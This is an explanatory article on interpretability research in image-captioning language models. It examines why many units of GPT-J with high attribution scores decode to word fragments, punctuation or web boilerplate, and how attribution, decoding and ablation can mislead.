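# Units in vision networks that influence the output but cannot be read: polysemanticity, distributed representation and decoding artefacts

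## What is a unit, what is attribution, and how is a unit turned into words?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One common approach tries to describe in words each of a network's units (or neurons), which are its smallest working parts. For networks that process images, researchers often first rank the units by how much each contributed to an answer, then translate the top units into words. Many of the translations make sense, but others are word fragments, punctuation or scraps of web-page boilerplate, even though these units rank among the most influential in the network. In the clearest published case, a 2023 study of an image-captioning system, about half of the highly ranked units failed a simple readability test. Those units are in the language model that receives the image, not in the image encoder that processes it first.

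### From pixels to visual tokens

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). For text, each vector stands for one token, a word or a piece of a word. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that cutting an image into square patches works well as a way to turn it into such a sequence. An image of H × W pixels, cut into squares of P × P pixels, gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into one vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The transformer then handles patches exactly as it would handle words. A vector that represents one image patch inside a transformer is called a visual token.

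This kind of image encoder produces no text. To get a caption, one has to pass its vectors to a language model, but the two networks use vectors of different lengths, with numbers that mean different things. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used a simple adapter, a single linear layer, to connect the image encoder BEIT to the language model GPT-J. BEIT had learned only by predicting the contents of masked-out parts of images, without any language, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, had been trained only on text. They froze both networks and trained only the linear layer, for 15,000 steps on captioned images. The layer converts each of BEIT's 196 vectors from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the width of GPT-J. GPT-J then receives 196 visual tokens, followed by three ordinary tokens for the words "A picture of", and continues the sequence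 with a caption.

The visual tokens take the place of word vectors in the input, but they match no word in the vocabulary; Merullo and colleagues call them soft prompts. The trained layer does not seem to turn an image patch showing a horse into something close to GPT-J's vector for "horse". Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked up the vocabulary tokens nearest to each projected patch and found that they fit the image no better than the neighbours of random vectors. So the step from picture to word happens inside the language model, which is the reason to look for it in that model's units.

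Later systems keep the same layout, but some use a more complex adapter. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), also uses one trained matrix. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors pass through a small network and then enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also injects features from several encoder layers directly into corresponding layers of the language model, which makes it harder to tell at what depth a given piece of visual information entered.

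*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which comes up often in this literature. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in its own linear projection into a shared space. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion false pairs per step. After training, a photograph of a cat lies close to the phrase "a photo of a cat", so one can classify an image by finding the nearest of several phrases.

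CLIP cannot generate text because it has no layer that scores every token in a vocabulary as a possible next word, so a researcher who wants to describe a vector in the shared space must supply candidate phrases and compare them with it. Systems like LLaVA take only the image encoder from CLIP and use a language model to generate the text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats CLIP-like models and caption-writing models as separate families.

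### What one unit does

Every transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it, so the vector at a given position is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. This running vector is the residual stream. For GPT-J, leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ does the following:

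$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}, \qquad m^{\ell} = W_{out}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{in}\,h^{\ell-1})$$

Here h is the residual stream, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP block. In many other transformers, the MLP block receives the vector after attention has added to it, but this difference doesn't affect the explanation below. The matrix W_in turns the 4,096 numbers of h into 16,384 numbers. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. W_out then maps the result back to 4,096 numbers.

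Each of the 16,384 numbers in the middle is one unit. Write Z_k for unit k's value before GELU, A_k for its value afterwards (its activation), and w_k for the 4,096 weights in W_out that belong to it. Then the matrix product is just a sum over units:

$$m = \sum_{k} A_k\, w_k$$

So a unit can only add some amount of a fixed vector, w_k, to the residual stream. The image determines the amount but not the direction.

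GPT-J has 28 layers and so 458,752 such units. Image encoders have them too, because vision transformers use the same MLP block. The "Large" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers of 4,096 units. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that many newer language models use a gated variant, in which a second matrix produces a multiplier for each unit. Each gated unit still has a fixed output vector, but its activation can now be large and negative as well as large and positive. A negative activation pushes the output away from whatever w_k would otherwise promote.

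### Ablation and attribution

Ablation is the direct way to find out whether a unit affects the output. One sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues count ablation among the methods with the strongest claim to show cause rather than correlation, but also among the most computationally demanding, because each unit needs its own run. Testing every unit in GPT-J would take 458,752 runs per image.

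Attribution replaces all those runs with an estimate. Suppose the model is about to produce the token c, say "horse". Before choosing, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, and y^c is the logit of "horse". The gradient of y^c with respect to a unit's value is the amount by which the logit would change per unit of change in that value. Multiply the gradient by the value itself, and the product estimates how much of the logit would vanish if the value dropped to zero. Schwettmann and colleagues define the attribution score of unit k for token c this way:

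$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z_k}$$

They use the value before GELU, a small departure from the usual "activation times gradient". Since GELU of zero is zero, the implied comparison is still with a network without the unit. The practical advantage is that a single backward pass gives the gradients for all units.

The score is near zero if either factor is near zero. This applies to a very active unit whose changes barely affect the logit, and to a silent unit to which the logit would be highly sensitive. Each score applies to only one image, one patch position and one word. Schwettmann and colleagues used the first noun of each generated caption, reasoning that it depends least on words the model has already produced. They call the measure a "rough heuristic", and the toy example below illustrates how rough it is.

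### Decoding a unit

At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the last hidden vector into logits. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the vector (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the results). The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer. This ranks the tokens by the logits they would have if the network ended there.

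To decode a unit, one applies the matrix to the unit's output vector w_k instead. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the unit promotes when it is active. Both procedures assume that vectors inside the network encode information in the same way as vectors at its end. This assumption holds better in some layers than in others.

An example network has a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of four tokens. Unit A has the output vector (1, 0, 0.5) and unit B has (0.02, 0.03, −0.05).

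| Token | Row in the unembedding matrix | Score from unit A | Score from unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (2, 0, 1) | 2.5 | −0.01 |
| pony | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| boat | (−1, 2, 0) | −1.0 | 0.04 |
| ; | (0, 0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.05 |

For instance, the score of "horse" for unit A is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. Unit A decodes to *horse, pony, ;, boat*, and anyone would label it a horse unit. Unit B decodes to *;, boat, pony, horse*, so it looks like a unit for semicolons and, to a lesser degree, boats. When the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, "horse" gets 69 per cent for unit A, while every token gets between 24 and 26 per cent for unit B. Unit B's scores barely differ, but they still produce a ranked list as long as unit A's.

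A real vocabulary makes this worse. Sorting always produces a top ten, however weak the scores, and with some 50,000 tokens, those ten will always score well above the average. Even if the scores were independent random draws from a bell curve, the tenth-highest would be about three and a half standard deviations above the mean. The sample lists that Schwettmann and colleagues published give the tokens and the unit's attribution score but no decoding scores, so a reader can only tell an A from a B by whether the words look related.

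Discarding every unit with small decoding scores would be premature, though, because each unit contributes its activation times its vector to the output. If unit B regularly had an activation of 50, it would raise the logit of ";" by 2.5, as much as unit A raises the logit of "horse" with an activation of 1.

The toy network also lets us check the attribution formula. If unit A is in the last layer, its output goes straight to the unembedding matrix. With Z = 3, GELU returns almost exactly 3 and the unit adds 7.49 to the logit of "horse"; the formula gives 7.59. With Z = 0.5, GELU returns only 0.35 and the unit adds 0.86, but the formula gives 1.08, which is about a quarter too high. A single GELU curve causes that error. A unit in layer 5 of GPT-J has 23 more layers after it, each with its own nonlinear functions, and the errors can go either way. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend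 using gradient scores to draw up a shortlist and ablation to confirm it.

### Two descriptions of the same unit

Decoding describes a unit by what it pushes the output towards. Vision researchers have traditionally described a unit by what activates it. They show the network many images, collect the ones on which the unit is most active, and look for what those images share. The patch structure also makes it easy to find which part of an image activates the unit. Schwettmann and colleagues arranged a unit's 196 activations in a 14 × 14 grid, enlarged the grid to the size of the image and kept the top 5 per cent to show the region the unit responds to.

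For some units, the description by images and the description by words agree. Schwettmann and colleagues report that unit 9058 in layer 12 of GPT-J is most active on image regions that contain water, across very different scenes, and decodes to "swimming", "swim", "fishes" and "water". The architecture doesn't guarantee this agreement, because the weights in W_in determine when a unit is active and separate weights in W_out determine what it adds. A unit could respond to water and promote unrelated tokens, such as commas. For units inside an image encoder, only the description by images is directly available, because the encoder has no unembedding matrix at its end.

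A unit can have one of the highest attribution scores for the word "horse" even though its output vector decodes only to word fragments and punctuation. How can the unit help to put that word in the caption if none of the tokens it promotes is related to horses?

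## What do the unreadable units look like, and how common are they?

High-scoring units that decode to punctuation or word fragments are common in GPT-J. Schwettmann and colleagues found them using photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, which GPT-J captioned by always choosing the most probable next token. The target word is the first noun in each caption, and if GPT-J splits it into several tokens, the scores are for the first token. Each unit has a separate score at every patch, which gives about 90 million scores per photograph, so the same unit can appear in the ranking several times.

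Most of the 100 top-scoring units per photograph are in layers 5 to 10. Visual information therefore seems to turn into words fairly early, in the first half of the network.

Schwettmann and colleagues used CLIPScore, which measures how close a text and an image lie in CLIP's shared space, to test whether the decoded words fit the photographs. The decoded words scored 23.43 on average with their own photographs and 21.74 in random pairings. The difference is in the expected direction but small. CLIP was trained on captions rather than lists of tokens, which may lower the score. The average could also reflect either a few excellent matches among many irrelevant ones or weak matches throughout.

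### The readability test

A unit passes the test if at least 7 of its top 10 decoded tokens are English words of three or more letters. Schwettmann and colleagues took the words from SCOWL, a set of word lists for spell-checkers, and accepted both American and British spellings. Of the high-scoring units, 50 per cent pass. Whether that is low depends partly on how many of GPT-J's other units would pass.

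Schwettmann and colleagues removed the failing units from their analyses of objects in images because these units decode mainly to word fragments or punctuation. They kept the units in one version of their ablation experiment. Their paper, posted in August 2023 and published in a conference workshop later that year, doesn't explain what these units do or why they score so highly.

### Seven photographs

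The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven randomly chosen photographs, with the first five decoded tokens of each unit. The 140 entries cover 108 different units. A label such as L9.u15864 means unit 15864 in layer 9.

Some of the lists are almost entirely readable. For one photograph, the water unit, L12.u9058, has the highest score, and units for rivers, lakes and coasts take most of the other places. For another, a tennis unit comes first, but the second entry decodes to "276", "PS", "ley", "room" and "Will". Two entries further down the list belong to L12.u2955, which decodes to "Untitled", "Welcome", "Newsletter" and two rows of equals signs. Together these look like the top of a web page or an email.

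The table below gives a rough count of the unreadable entries. An entry counts as unreadable if its five printed tokens do not point to a shared thing or activity. Some cases are debatable ("print", "handle", "thing", "catch" and "error" could all come from programming), so a more generous reader might lower some of the counts by two or three. The last two columns give the score needed to enter the top 20 and the best score of L9.u15864, the unit that appears in the most photographs.

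| Photograph, by its readable units | Unreadable entries of 20 | Lowest score in the top 20 | Best score of L9.u15864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: animals, aircraft | 3 | 0.0048 | not in the top 20 |
| 2: ball sports | 12 | 0.0026 | 0.0034 |
| 3: exercise, training | 13 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 |
| 4: houses, food | 6 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| 5: tennis | 14 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 |
| 6: cars | 3 | 0.0044 | not in the top 20 |
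| 7: rivers, swimming | 1 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 |

By this count, 52 of the 140 entries (37 per cent) are unreadable. This figure is not directly comparable with the half that failed the formal test, because that test counts dictionary words regardless of whether they have anything in common.

The share of unreadable entries varies a great deal between photographs. The car photograph has only 3, and its top ten entries, which include drivers, traffic, chassis and automobiles, are all readable. The third photograph has 13, including its highest-scoring entry, L10.u927, which scores 0.0087 and decodes to "onds", "rog", "lys", "arrow" and "ond".

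Most of the unreadable entries in the third photograph come from patch 73. Ten of that patch's 11 entries are unreadable, compared with three of the nine from the other two patches. The difference between the photographs may therefore depend less on their subjects than on what happens at a few patches, though a single photograph isn't much evidence for this.

Depth seems to matter too. The supplement's table lists seven units from layers 1, 2, 18 and 20, and none can be read as a common thing or activity. The readable units all lie between layers 4 and 17, but so do many unreadable ones, including those that recur most often.

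### The same few units keep coming back

Only six of the 108 units appear in more than one photograph:

| Unit | First five decoded tokens | Photographs | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9.u15864 | `lihood`, `/**`, `Advertisements`, `.".`, `"""` | 5 | 0.0022–0.0036 |
| L10.u4819 | `çĶ°`, `¬¼`, `"""`, `Marketable`, `å§` | 3 | 0.0024–0.0051 |
| L10.u927 | `onds`, `rog`, `lys`, `arrow`, `ond` | 3 | 0.0027–0.0087 |
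| L9.u3561 | `mix`, `CRC`, `critically`, `gulf`, `mechanically` | 3 | 0.0040–0.0076 |
| L8.u15435 | `tennis`, `tournaments`, `tournament`, `golf`, `racing` | 2 | 0.0029–0.0038 |
| L5.u9667 | `workouts`, `workout`, `Training`, `trainer`, `exercises` | 2 | 0.0034–0.0081 |

The four units that appear in three or more photographs are all unreadable. One of them, L9.u15864, appears in the photographs of ball sports, exercise, houses, tennis and rivers. The two readable units appear in two photographs each. The tennis unit appears in the ball-sports and tennis photographs, and the workout unit in the ball-sports and exercise photographs. Not all unreadable units recur, since L12.u2955, the unit with the newsletter words, appears in only one photograph.

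L9.u15864 might contribute about the same amount to all seven captions. Its scores in the table vary little, from 0.0022 to 0.0036. In the two photographs where it is missing, the cutoff for the top 20 was higher, at 0.0044 in one and 0.0048 in the other, so we can conclude only that other units scored higher there. This would also help to explain why photographs with strong subject units, such as the one with cars, have so few unreadable entries, since the subject units take their places in the top 20.

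Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether their method simply picks out units that are active on every image. They chose ten diverse categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found the top 100 units for each of 200 training images per category. They removed units that failed the readability test, then kept the 20 in each category that made the top 100 for the most images. On new images, each category's units were more active for that category than for the others.

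This is good evidence that the readable units respond to particular subjects, but the experiment did not test units like L9.u15864, which the filter had already removed. If some high-scoring units are active on nearly every image, the most likely candidates are the unreadable ones that recur across subjects.

### Some of the strange symbols are display effects

L10.u4819 looks like the least readable unit, with tokens such as "çĶ°" and "å§", though they look strange partly because of how they are printed.

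GPT-J uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, an earlier language model, which builds its vocabulary from bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) rather than whole characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of text, an English letter takes one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three. To make every token printable, the tokenizer displays each byte as one stand-in character. For 188 bytes, the stand-in is the character with the same number in Unicode. The other 68, which include the space and control codes, are displayed as characters numbered from 256 onwards.

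To recover the original text, one has to turn the stand-ins back into bytes. In "çĶ°", the "ç" is character 231 and so stands for byte 231, or E7 in hexadecimal notation. "Ķ" is character 310, the stand-in for byte 148, or 94. "°" is character 176, or B0. The three bytes E7 94 B0, written in binary, are:

$$1110\,\mathbf{0111}\quad 10\,\mathbf{010100}\quad 10\,\mathbf{110000}$$

The first digits of each byte only mark its place in the character. The bold digits together form 0111 0101 0011 0000, which is 7530 in hexadecimal, the Unicode number of 田. This is an ordinary Chinese and Japanese character meaning "field". The same procedure gives:

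| As printed | Bytes | Original text |
|---|---|---|
| `çĶ°` | E7 94 B0 | 田 |
| `âĢ¦` | E2 80 A6 | … (an ellipsis) |
| `Â®` | C2 AE | ® |
| `¬¼` | AC BC | the last two bytes of a character, for example 鬼 ("ghost") |
| `å§` | E5 A7 | the first two bytes of any of 64 characters, including 始 ("begin") |

The last two tokens are real fragments that don't correspond to any character on their own, just as "lihood" isn't a word without "like" in front of it.

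The supplement also misprints a token of L9.u15864 as three curly quotation marks. The tokenizer would display a real curly closing mark as "âĢĿ", so these must be straight quotation marks that the typesetting software changed. Three straight quotation marks open a block of documentation in Python, and "/**" does the same in Java. At least two of the unit's five tokens therefore look like computer code.

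The conversion makes the list for L1.u8731 easier to read. The entries "âĢ¦", "[âĢ¦]", "âĢ¦", "..." and "Will" are four versions of an ellipsis and one word. The theme is clear, although it has no obvious connection with a photograph of tennis. The conversion also helps a little with L12.u6426, where "®" fits with "Productions" and "Ltd" but less well with "syndrome". It doesn't help much with L10.u4819, where a Chinese character, pieces of two others, a code marker and the word "Marketable" still have nothing obvious in common.

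### What the test gets wrong

The ellipsis unit fails the readability test because only one of its first five tokens, "Will", is a dictionary word of three letters or more. Even if the next five were all words, it would score only 6 out of 10. L9.u15864 and L10.u4819 fail for the same reason, with "Advertisements" and "Marketable" as their only words. Of the three, only the ellipsis unit has a clear theme.

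Other failing units have patterns that the test can't detect. L12.u8390 decodes to the fragments "etheless", "viously", "theless", "bsite" and "terday", which are the ends of common words (nonetheless, previously, nevertheless, website and yesterday). L2.u14243, from the car photograph, has "ousel" and "riages" among its tokens, which make "carousel" and "carriages" with "car" in front. Two fragments could easily be a coincidence, but they are also what we would expect from a unit that promotes continuations of "car".

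Errors in the other direction are just as easy to find. L12.u4638 decodes to "wash", "Darkness", "Caps", "blush" and "Highest", and L9.u5970 to "construct", "performance", "global", "competing" and "transact". Neither list has a recognisable theme, but all ten tokens are dictionary words, so each unit passes if at least two of its next five tokens are also words. L9.u3561, one of the four unreadable units that recur, already has four dictionary words among its first five tokens.

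The test also considers only a unit's words, so it misses how well the unit locates objects in the image. In another example from the supplement, L11.u14710 decodes to "Search", "Follow", "Early", "Compar" and "Category", which resemble a website menu. For one photograph, Schwettmann and colleagues compared the region where each top unit was most active with the outlines that COCO's annotators had drawn around the objects. They measured overlap by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. L8.u13681, a food unit ("sandwiches", "foods", "salad"), scored 0.45. The website-menu unit scored 0.41, so it located the object almost as well, although its words have nothing to do with food.

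The 50 per cent figure is therefore best understood as the share of units whose tokens are mostly English words. The share with a recognisable theme could be higher or lower, depending on whether units with a theme but few whole words, such as those that list ellipses or word endings, outnumber units with unrelated words, such as "wash" and "Darkness". The supplement's table includes borderline cases of both kinds.

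### The same pattern in other models

Later studies found similar lists in newer systems. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) examined a version of LLaVA that uses the language model LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, and a similar system, InstructBLIP, that uses Vicuna-7B. They ranked the units in both by the attribution score of Schwettmann and colleagues, taking each unit's highest score over all patches, and compared the results with those from their own score.

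The main example is a photograph that both LLaVA and InstructBLIP described with the word "church". None of the six units listed for the attribution score decodes to anything related to churches. Those in LLaVA decode to "dex", "igung", "nomin" and "pill", or to commas and "bird". In InstructBLIP, one of the top three units decodes to "Хронологија" (Serbian for "chronology"), "Archivlink" (German for "archive link") and arrow symbols, which looks like the web boilerplate in GPT-J but in more languages.

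The units they selected with their own score are much easier to read. The best one in LLaVA decodes to "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen". But the way the score works makes this almost inevitable. In the notation used above, the score of unit k for token t is:

$$s_{k,t} = A_k\,(u_t \cdot w_k)$$

Here u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and A_k is the unit's activation at the last position before the new word. The expression in brackets is the unit's decoding score for that token. A unit therefore ranks highly for "church" only if it promotes "church" directly or has a very large activation. Because this method ranks units partly by their decoding scores, it favours readable units and can't show that the units with high attribution scores were the wrong ones. It also measures activations at the end of the prompt instead of at the image patches,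 and most of the units it finds are in later layers.

Pan and colleagues also measured how similar the decoded tokens were to the nouns in the captions, for the top ten units per noun in 1,000 images. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, the attribution score reached 0.652 in LLaVA and 0.339 in InstructBLIP, while their own score reached 0.794 and 0.726. This comparison is circular in the same way, and BERTScore seems unreliable for such lists. In InstructBLIP, choosing the most active units gave 0.626, nearly twice the result of the attribution score, although the top unit in the church example decodes mostly to emoticons. On the two other similarity measures, choosing by activity and choosing by attribution score were nearly level.

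Selecting units more strictly still leaves many fragments. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, worked with MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They removed an object, such as a bicycle, from a photograph and filled the gap with background. They first kept the units whose activation at some patch was clearly higher with the object than without it, then narrowed these to units with a high product of activation and gradient for the object's name. This selection does not depend on what the units decode to.

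They published decoded tokens for 15 of these units, five each for pizza, traffic light and bicycle. Only a few of the lists consist mainly of related whole words, such as "ride", "rode", "horse" and "horses" for the bicycle. About five have no visible theme, such as "dorf", "tring", "jú", "ça" and "SError" for the pizza. Most of the others consist of fragments related to the object, such as "bi", "cy", "cycle", "Bi" and "cycles" for the bicycle, or "street", "lam" and "bul" (probably from "lamp" and "bulb") for the traffic light.

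Some of these fragments may be tokens the model needs to write the caption. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, against about 50,000 for GPT-J, so it splits more words into pieces. Two of the pizza units promote mainly "p" and "P". If the word "pizza" begins with the token "p", these units help to write it. One caption supports this. When Sato and Takagi added noise to the units that the attribution score had selected for pizza, the model wrote "The image shows a", followed by a long run of the letter p.

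The readability test would work poorly on these lists. One bicycle unit decodes to "cy", "bi", "Cy", "Bi" and "cycle". Only "cycle" is a word of three or more letters, so the unit would fail whatever tokens came next. A traffic-light unit with "crew", "brig", "kadem", "rim" and "unker" has three dictionary words and could still pass. Neither Sato and Takagi nor Pan and colleagues report what share of their units is unreadable, so their examples show that such units occur in newer models, but not that they are as common as in GPT-J.

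## Do the unreadable units really drive the output?

GPT-J's top-scoring units do affect its captions, at least as a group. Schwettmann and colleagues removed units in order of attribution score and measured how the probability of the caption's first noun changed, using every image in COCO's validation set. Removing the top 6,400 units, about 1.4 per cent of the total, reduced the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers barely changed it.

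Random units are an easy comparison to beat, though. The score favours units that are active on the image, while many random units may be almost silent, so removing them would change little. The experiment therefore shows that the score finds influential units much more often than chance would, but not how accurately it ranks them. A harder comparison would remove units that are just as active but have low scores.

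Judging by the scores, no single unit seems to matter much. Each score estimates a change in the noun's logit, and the 20 highest for the first of the seven photographs in the supplement add up to 0.155. Lowering the logit by that much would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 46 per cent. L9.u15864, the unreadable unit that appears in the most photographs, never scores above 0.0036, which would change that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The real effects could be larger, because each score covers one patch and ablation removes the unit everywhere. But a fall from 50 to 10 per cent requires a change of about 2.2 in the logit, so it probably comes from a great many small contributions.

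### Removing all the top units, or only the readable ones

Schwettmann and colleagues ran two versions of the ablation. One removed the top units whether or not they had passed the readability test, and the other removed only units that had passed it. The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* shows the resulting captions for eight photographs, with 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 6,400 units removed.

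GPT-J originally captioned one photograph "a dog with a cat". Removing the top 100 units, readable or not, changed the caption to "a lion and a zebra". Removing only readable units left the dog and the cat in the caption until 800 were gone. For another photograph, removing just the top 50 units overall changed "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake", but the caption still mentioned surfing after 1,600 readable units were removed. The pattern was reversed for "a cake with a message written on it". Removing the top 400 units overall left that caption unchanged, but removing 100 readable units changed it to "a cake for a friend's birthday", and removing 1,600 changed it to "a poster for the film".

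The surfing example is less clear than it looks, because the scores measure influence on the first noun, "man", which stayed in the caption through the first 50 removals while "surfing" disappeared. The table below therefore shows, for each of the eight captions, how many units had been removed when the first noun first changed.

| Original caption | First noun | All top units | Readable units only |
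|---|---|---|---|
| a man and his horse | man | 100 | 200 |
| a dog with a cat | dog | 100 | 800 |
| a man standing on a rock in the sea | man | 200 | 400 |
| the facade of the cathedral | facade | 400 | 800 |
| the team during the match | team | 400 | no change by 6,400 |
| a man surfing on a wave | man | 1,600 | 800 |
| a cake with a message written on it | cake | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| the bridge at night | bridge | 3,200 | 50 |

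If the scores are equally accurate for readable and unreadable units, the noun should disappear sooner in the "all" column, as it does for the first five captions. This is because the top 100 units overall have higher scores than the top 100 readable units, which include units from further down the ranking.

Now suppose instead that the unreadable units do nothing. Since about half of the top units are readable, one would have to remove about twice as many units of every kind to do the same damage. The captions with the surfer and the cake fit this exactly. The bridge fits neither assumption, and would make sense if some of the unreadable units were lowering the score of "bridge". (All this assumes that both versions removed the same number of units in each row, as the layout of the supplement's table suggests.)

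The comparison suggests that the unreadable units have some effect, but eight captions are weak evidence. GPT-J always output the most probable token, so a tiny change in probability can replace one noun with another when the two are nearly tied. The dog and the cat were missing from the captions after 100 removals of every kind, present again after 200 and missing again after 400.

Averages over many images would be more reliable, and the supplement reports that the captions became much less similar to the originals in both versions. However, it measures similarity with BERTScore, which scores "a tiger" at 0.67 against "a dog with a cat" but "a cake" at only 0.59 against the longer cake caption. We therefore can't tell from a lower score whether the caption lost its subject.

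The direct test would be to remove only the unreadable units and compare the damage with that from removing readable units with similar scores. Schwettmann and colleagues do not report this test.

### Where the score gets the sign wrong

Without that test, the case for any single unreadable unit rests on its attribution score. One weakness of the score comes from its use of the value before GELU, Z. Take a unit in GPT-J's last layer, and suppose that raising its activation by 1 raises the noun's logit by 1. Its true contribution, compared with a network in which Z is zero, is then simply GELU(Z). The score is Z times the slope of GELU at Z:

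| Value before GELU | True contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.996 | 3.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.434 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | −0.001 |
| −1 | −0.159 | +0.083 |
| −2 | −0.046 | +0.170 |

For positive values, the score is somewhat too high, as in the toy network. At −1, the score has the wrong sign, so a unit that lowers the noun's logit appears to raise it.

The reason is that as Z falls below zero, GELU dips to about −0.17 near Z = −0.75, then rises back towards zero. To the left of this minimum the slope is negative, and multiplying a negative value by a negative slope gives a positive score. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the score is almost zero where the unit's output is most negative.

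These false positive scores can't exceed about 0.2 in this example, the score of a weakly active unit with Z just under 0.3. To reach the top 20, such a unit would need an unusually large effect on the logit per unit of activation. The error is probably more common further down the ranking, among the thousands of units that the larger ablations removed. The supplement doesn't list the values of Z, so readers can't check which units the error affects.

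The more usual score, activation times gradient, avoids this problem. For the unit with Z = −1, it gives −0.159 × 1, which is exactly right. Sato and Takagi used this score for MiniGPT-4 and still found units that decode to fragments, so the GELU error can't be the whole explanation.

### Saturation and self-repair

For units in earlier layers, both versions of the score face a further difficulty. A gradient describes what happens when a unit's value changes slightly, while ablation changes it all the way to zero. If the later layers respond differently to small and large changes, the two measures disagree. Three simple cases show how:

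| What a later part of the network does | What the unit adds | Score | Effect of removing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on its input, up to a maximum of 1 | 2, the whole input | 0 | 1 |
| Passes on only what exceeds 1 | 1, out of a total input of 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fills any shortfall below 1 | 1.2, the whole input | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The first case is saturation. The input is 2, well above the maximum, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero, but removing the unit takes the output from 1 to 0. Attention can behave like this because an attention block's weights across positions must add up to 1. Once one position has nearly all the weight, raising its score slightly has almost no effect.

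In the second case, the score is ten times too high. The input is just above the threshold, where every small change affects the output, but most of what the unit adds only brings the input up to the threshold. This is the more worrying error because it could rank units that hardly matter near the top.

The third case is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a removed unit. Here the unit supplies the whole signal of 1.2, but when it is removed, a backup supplies 1. The score describes fairly well what the unit contributes in the intact network, but greatly overstates how much worse the output gets when the unit is ablated. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that a unit contributed nothing.

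Removing thousands of units at once partly avoids self-repair, because some of the backups are removed too, but then we can't tell which units mattered. Averaging the gradient over several steps between zero and the unit's actual value can also reduce the first two errors. Integrated gradients, a method that Schwettmann and colleagues cite as related to theirs, is based on this idea, but it takes several passes through the network instead of one.

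All these errors can affect readable units as easily as unreadable ones. To explain why so many high-scoring units decode to fragments, we would need an error that raises the scores of unreadable units more than those of readable ones.

### Most of the high scores come from one or two patches

One candidate is the patches where the high scores occur. In the supplement's lists for the seven photographs, 111 of the 140 entries are at the two most common patches for their photograph, although two patches make up only 1 per cent of an image. For the photograph of cars, all 20 entries are at its two most common patches, with 19 at patch 132. The photograph of ball sports has the fewest such entries, with 10.

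The simplest explanation is that these patches show the object. Most units that score highly at patch 132 decode to words about cars and driving, as we would expect if the patch showed part of a car. But vision transformers also have patches whose vectors encode something other than what the patch shows.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied these patches mainly in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They measured the norm, or length, of each patch's output vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37 per cent were above 150, which would be four or five patches in an image with 196. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as the typical vector. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that looked very similar to their neighbours, such as plain background.

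Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on these vectors to find out what they contain. The models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7 per cent of the time from an ordinary patch's vector, but 22.8 per cent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of car models, a classifier given one ordinary patch vector was right 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent for one outlier.

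Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses them to store information about the whole image. To test this, they retrained the encoders with a few extra input tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. The outliers disappeared from the patches. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and the score of a method that finds objects using its patch vectors rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark.

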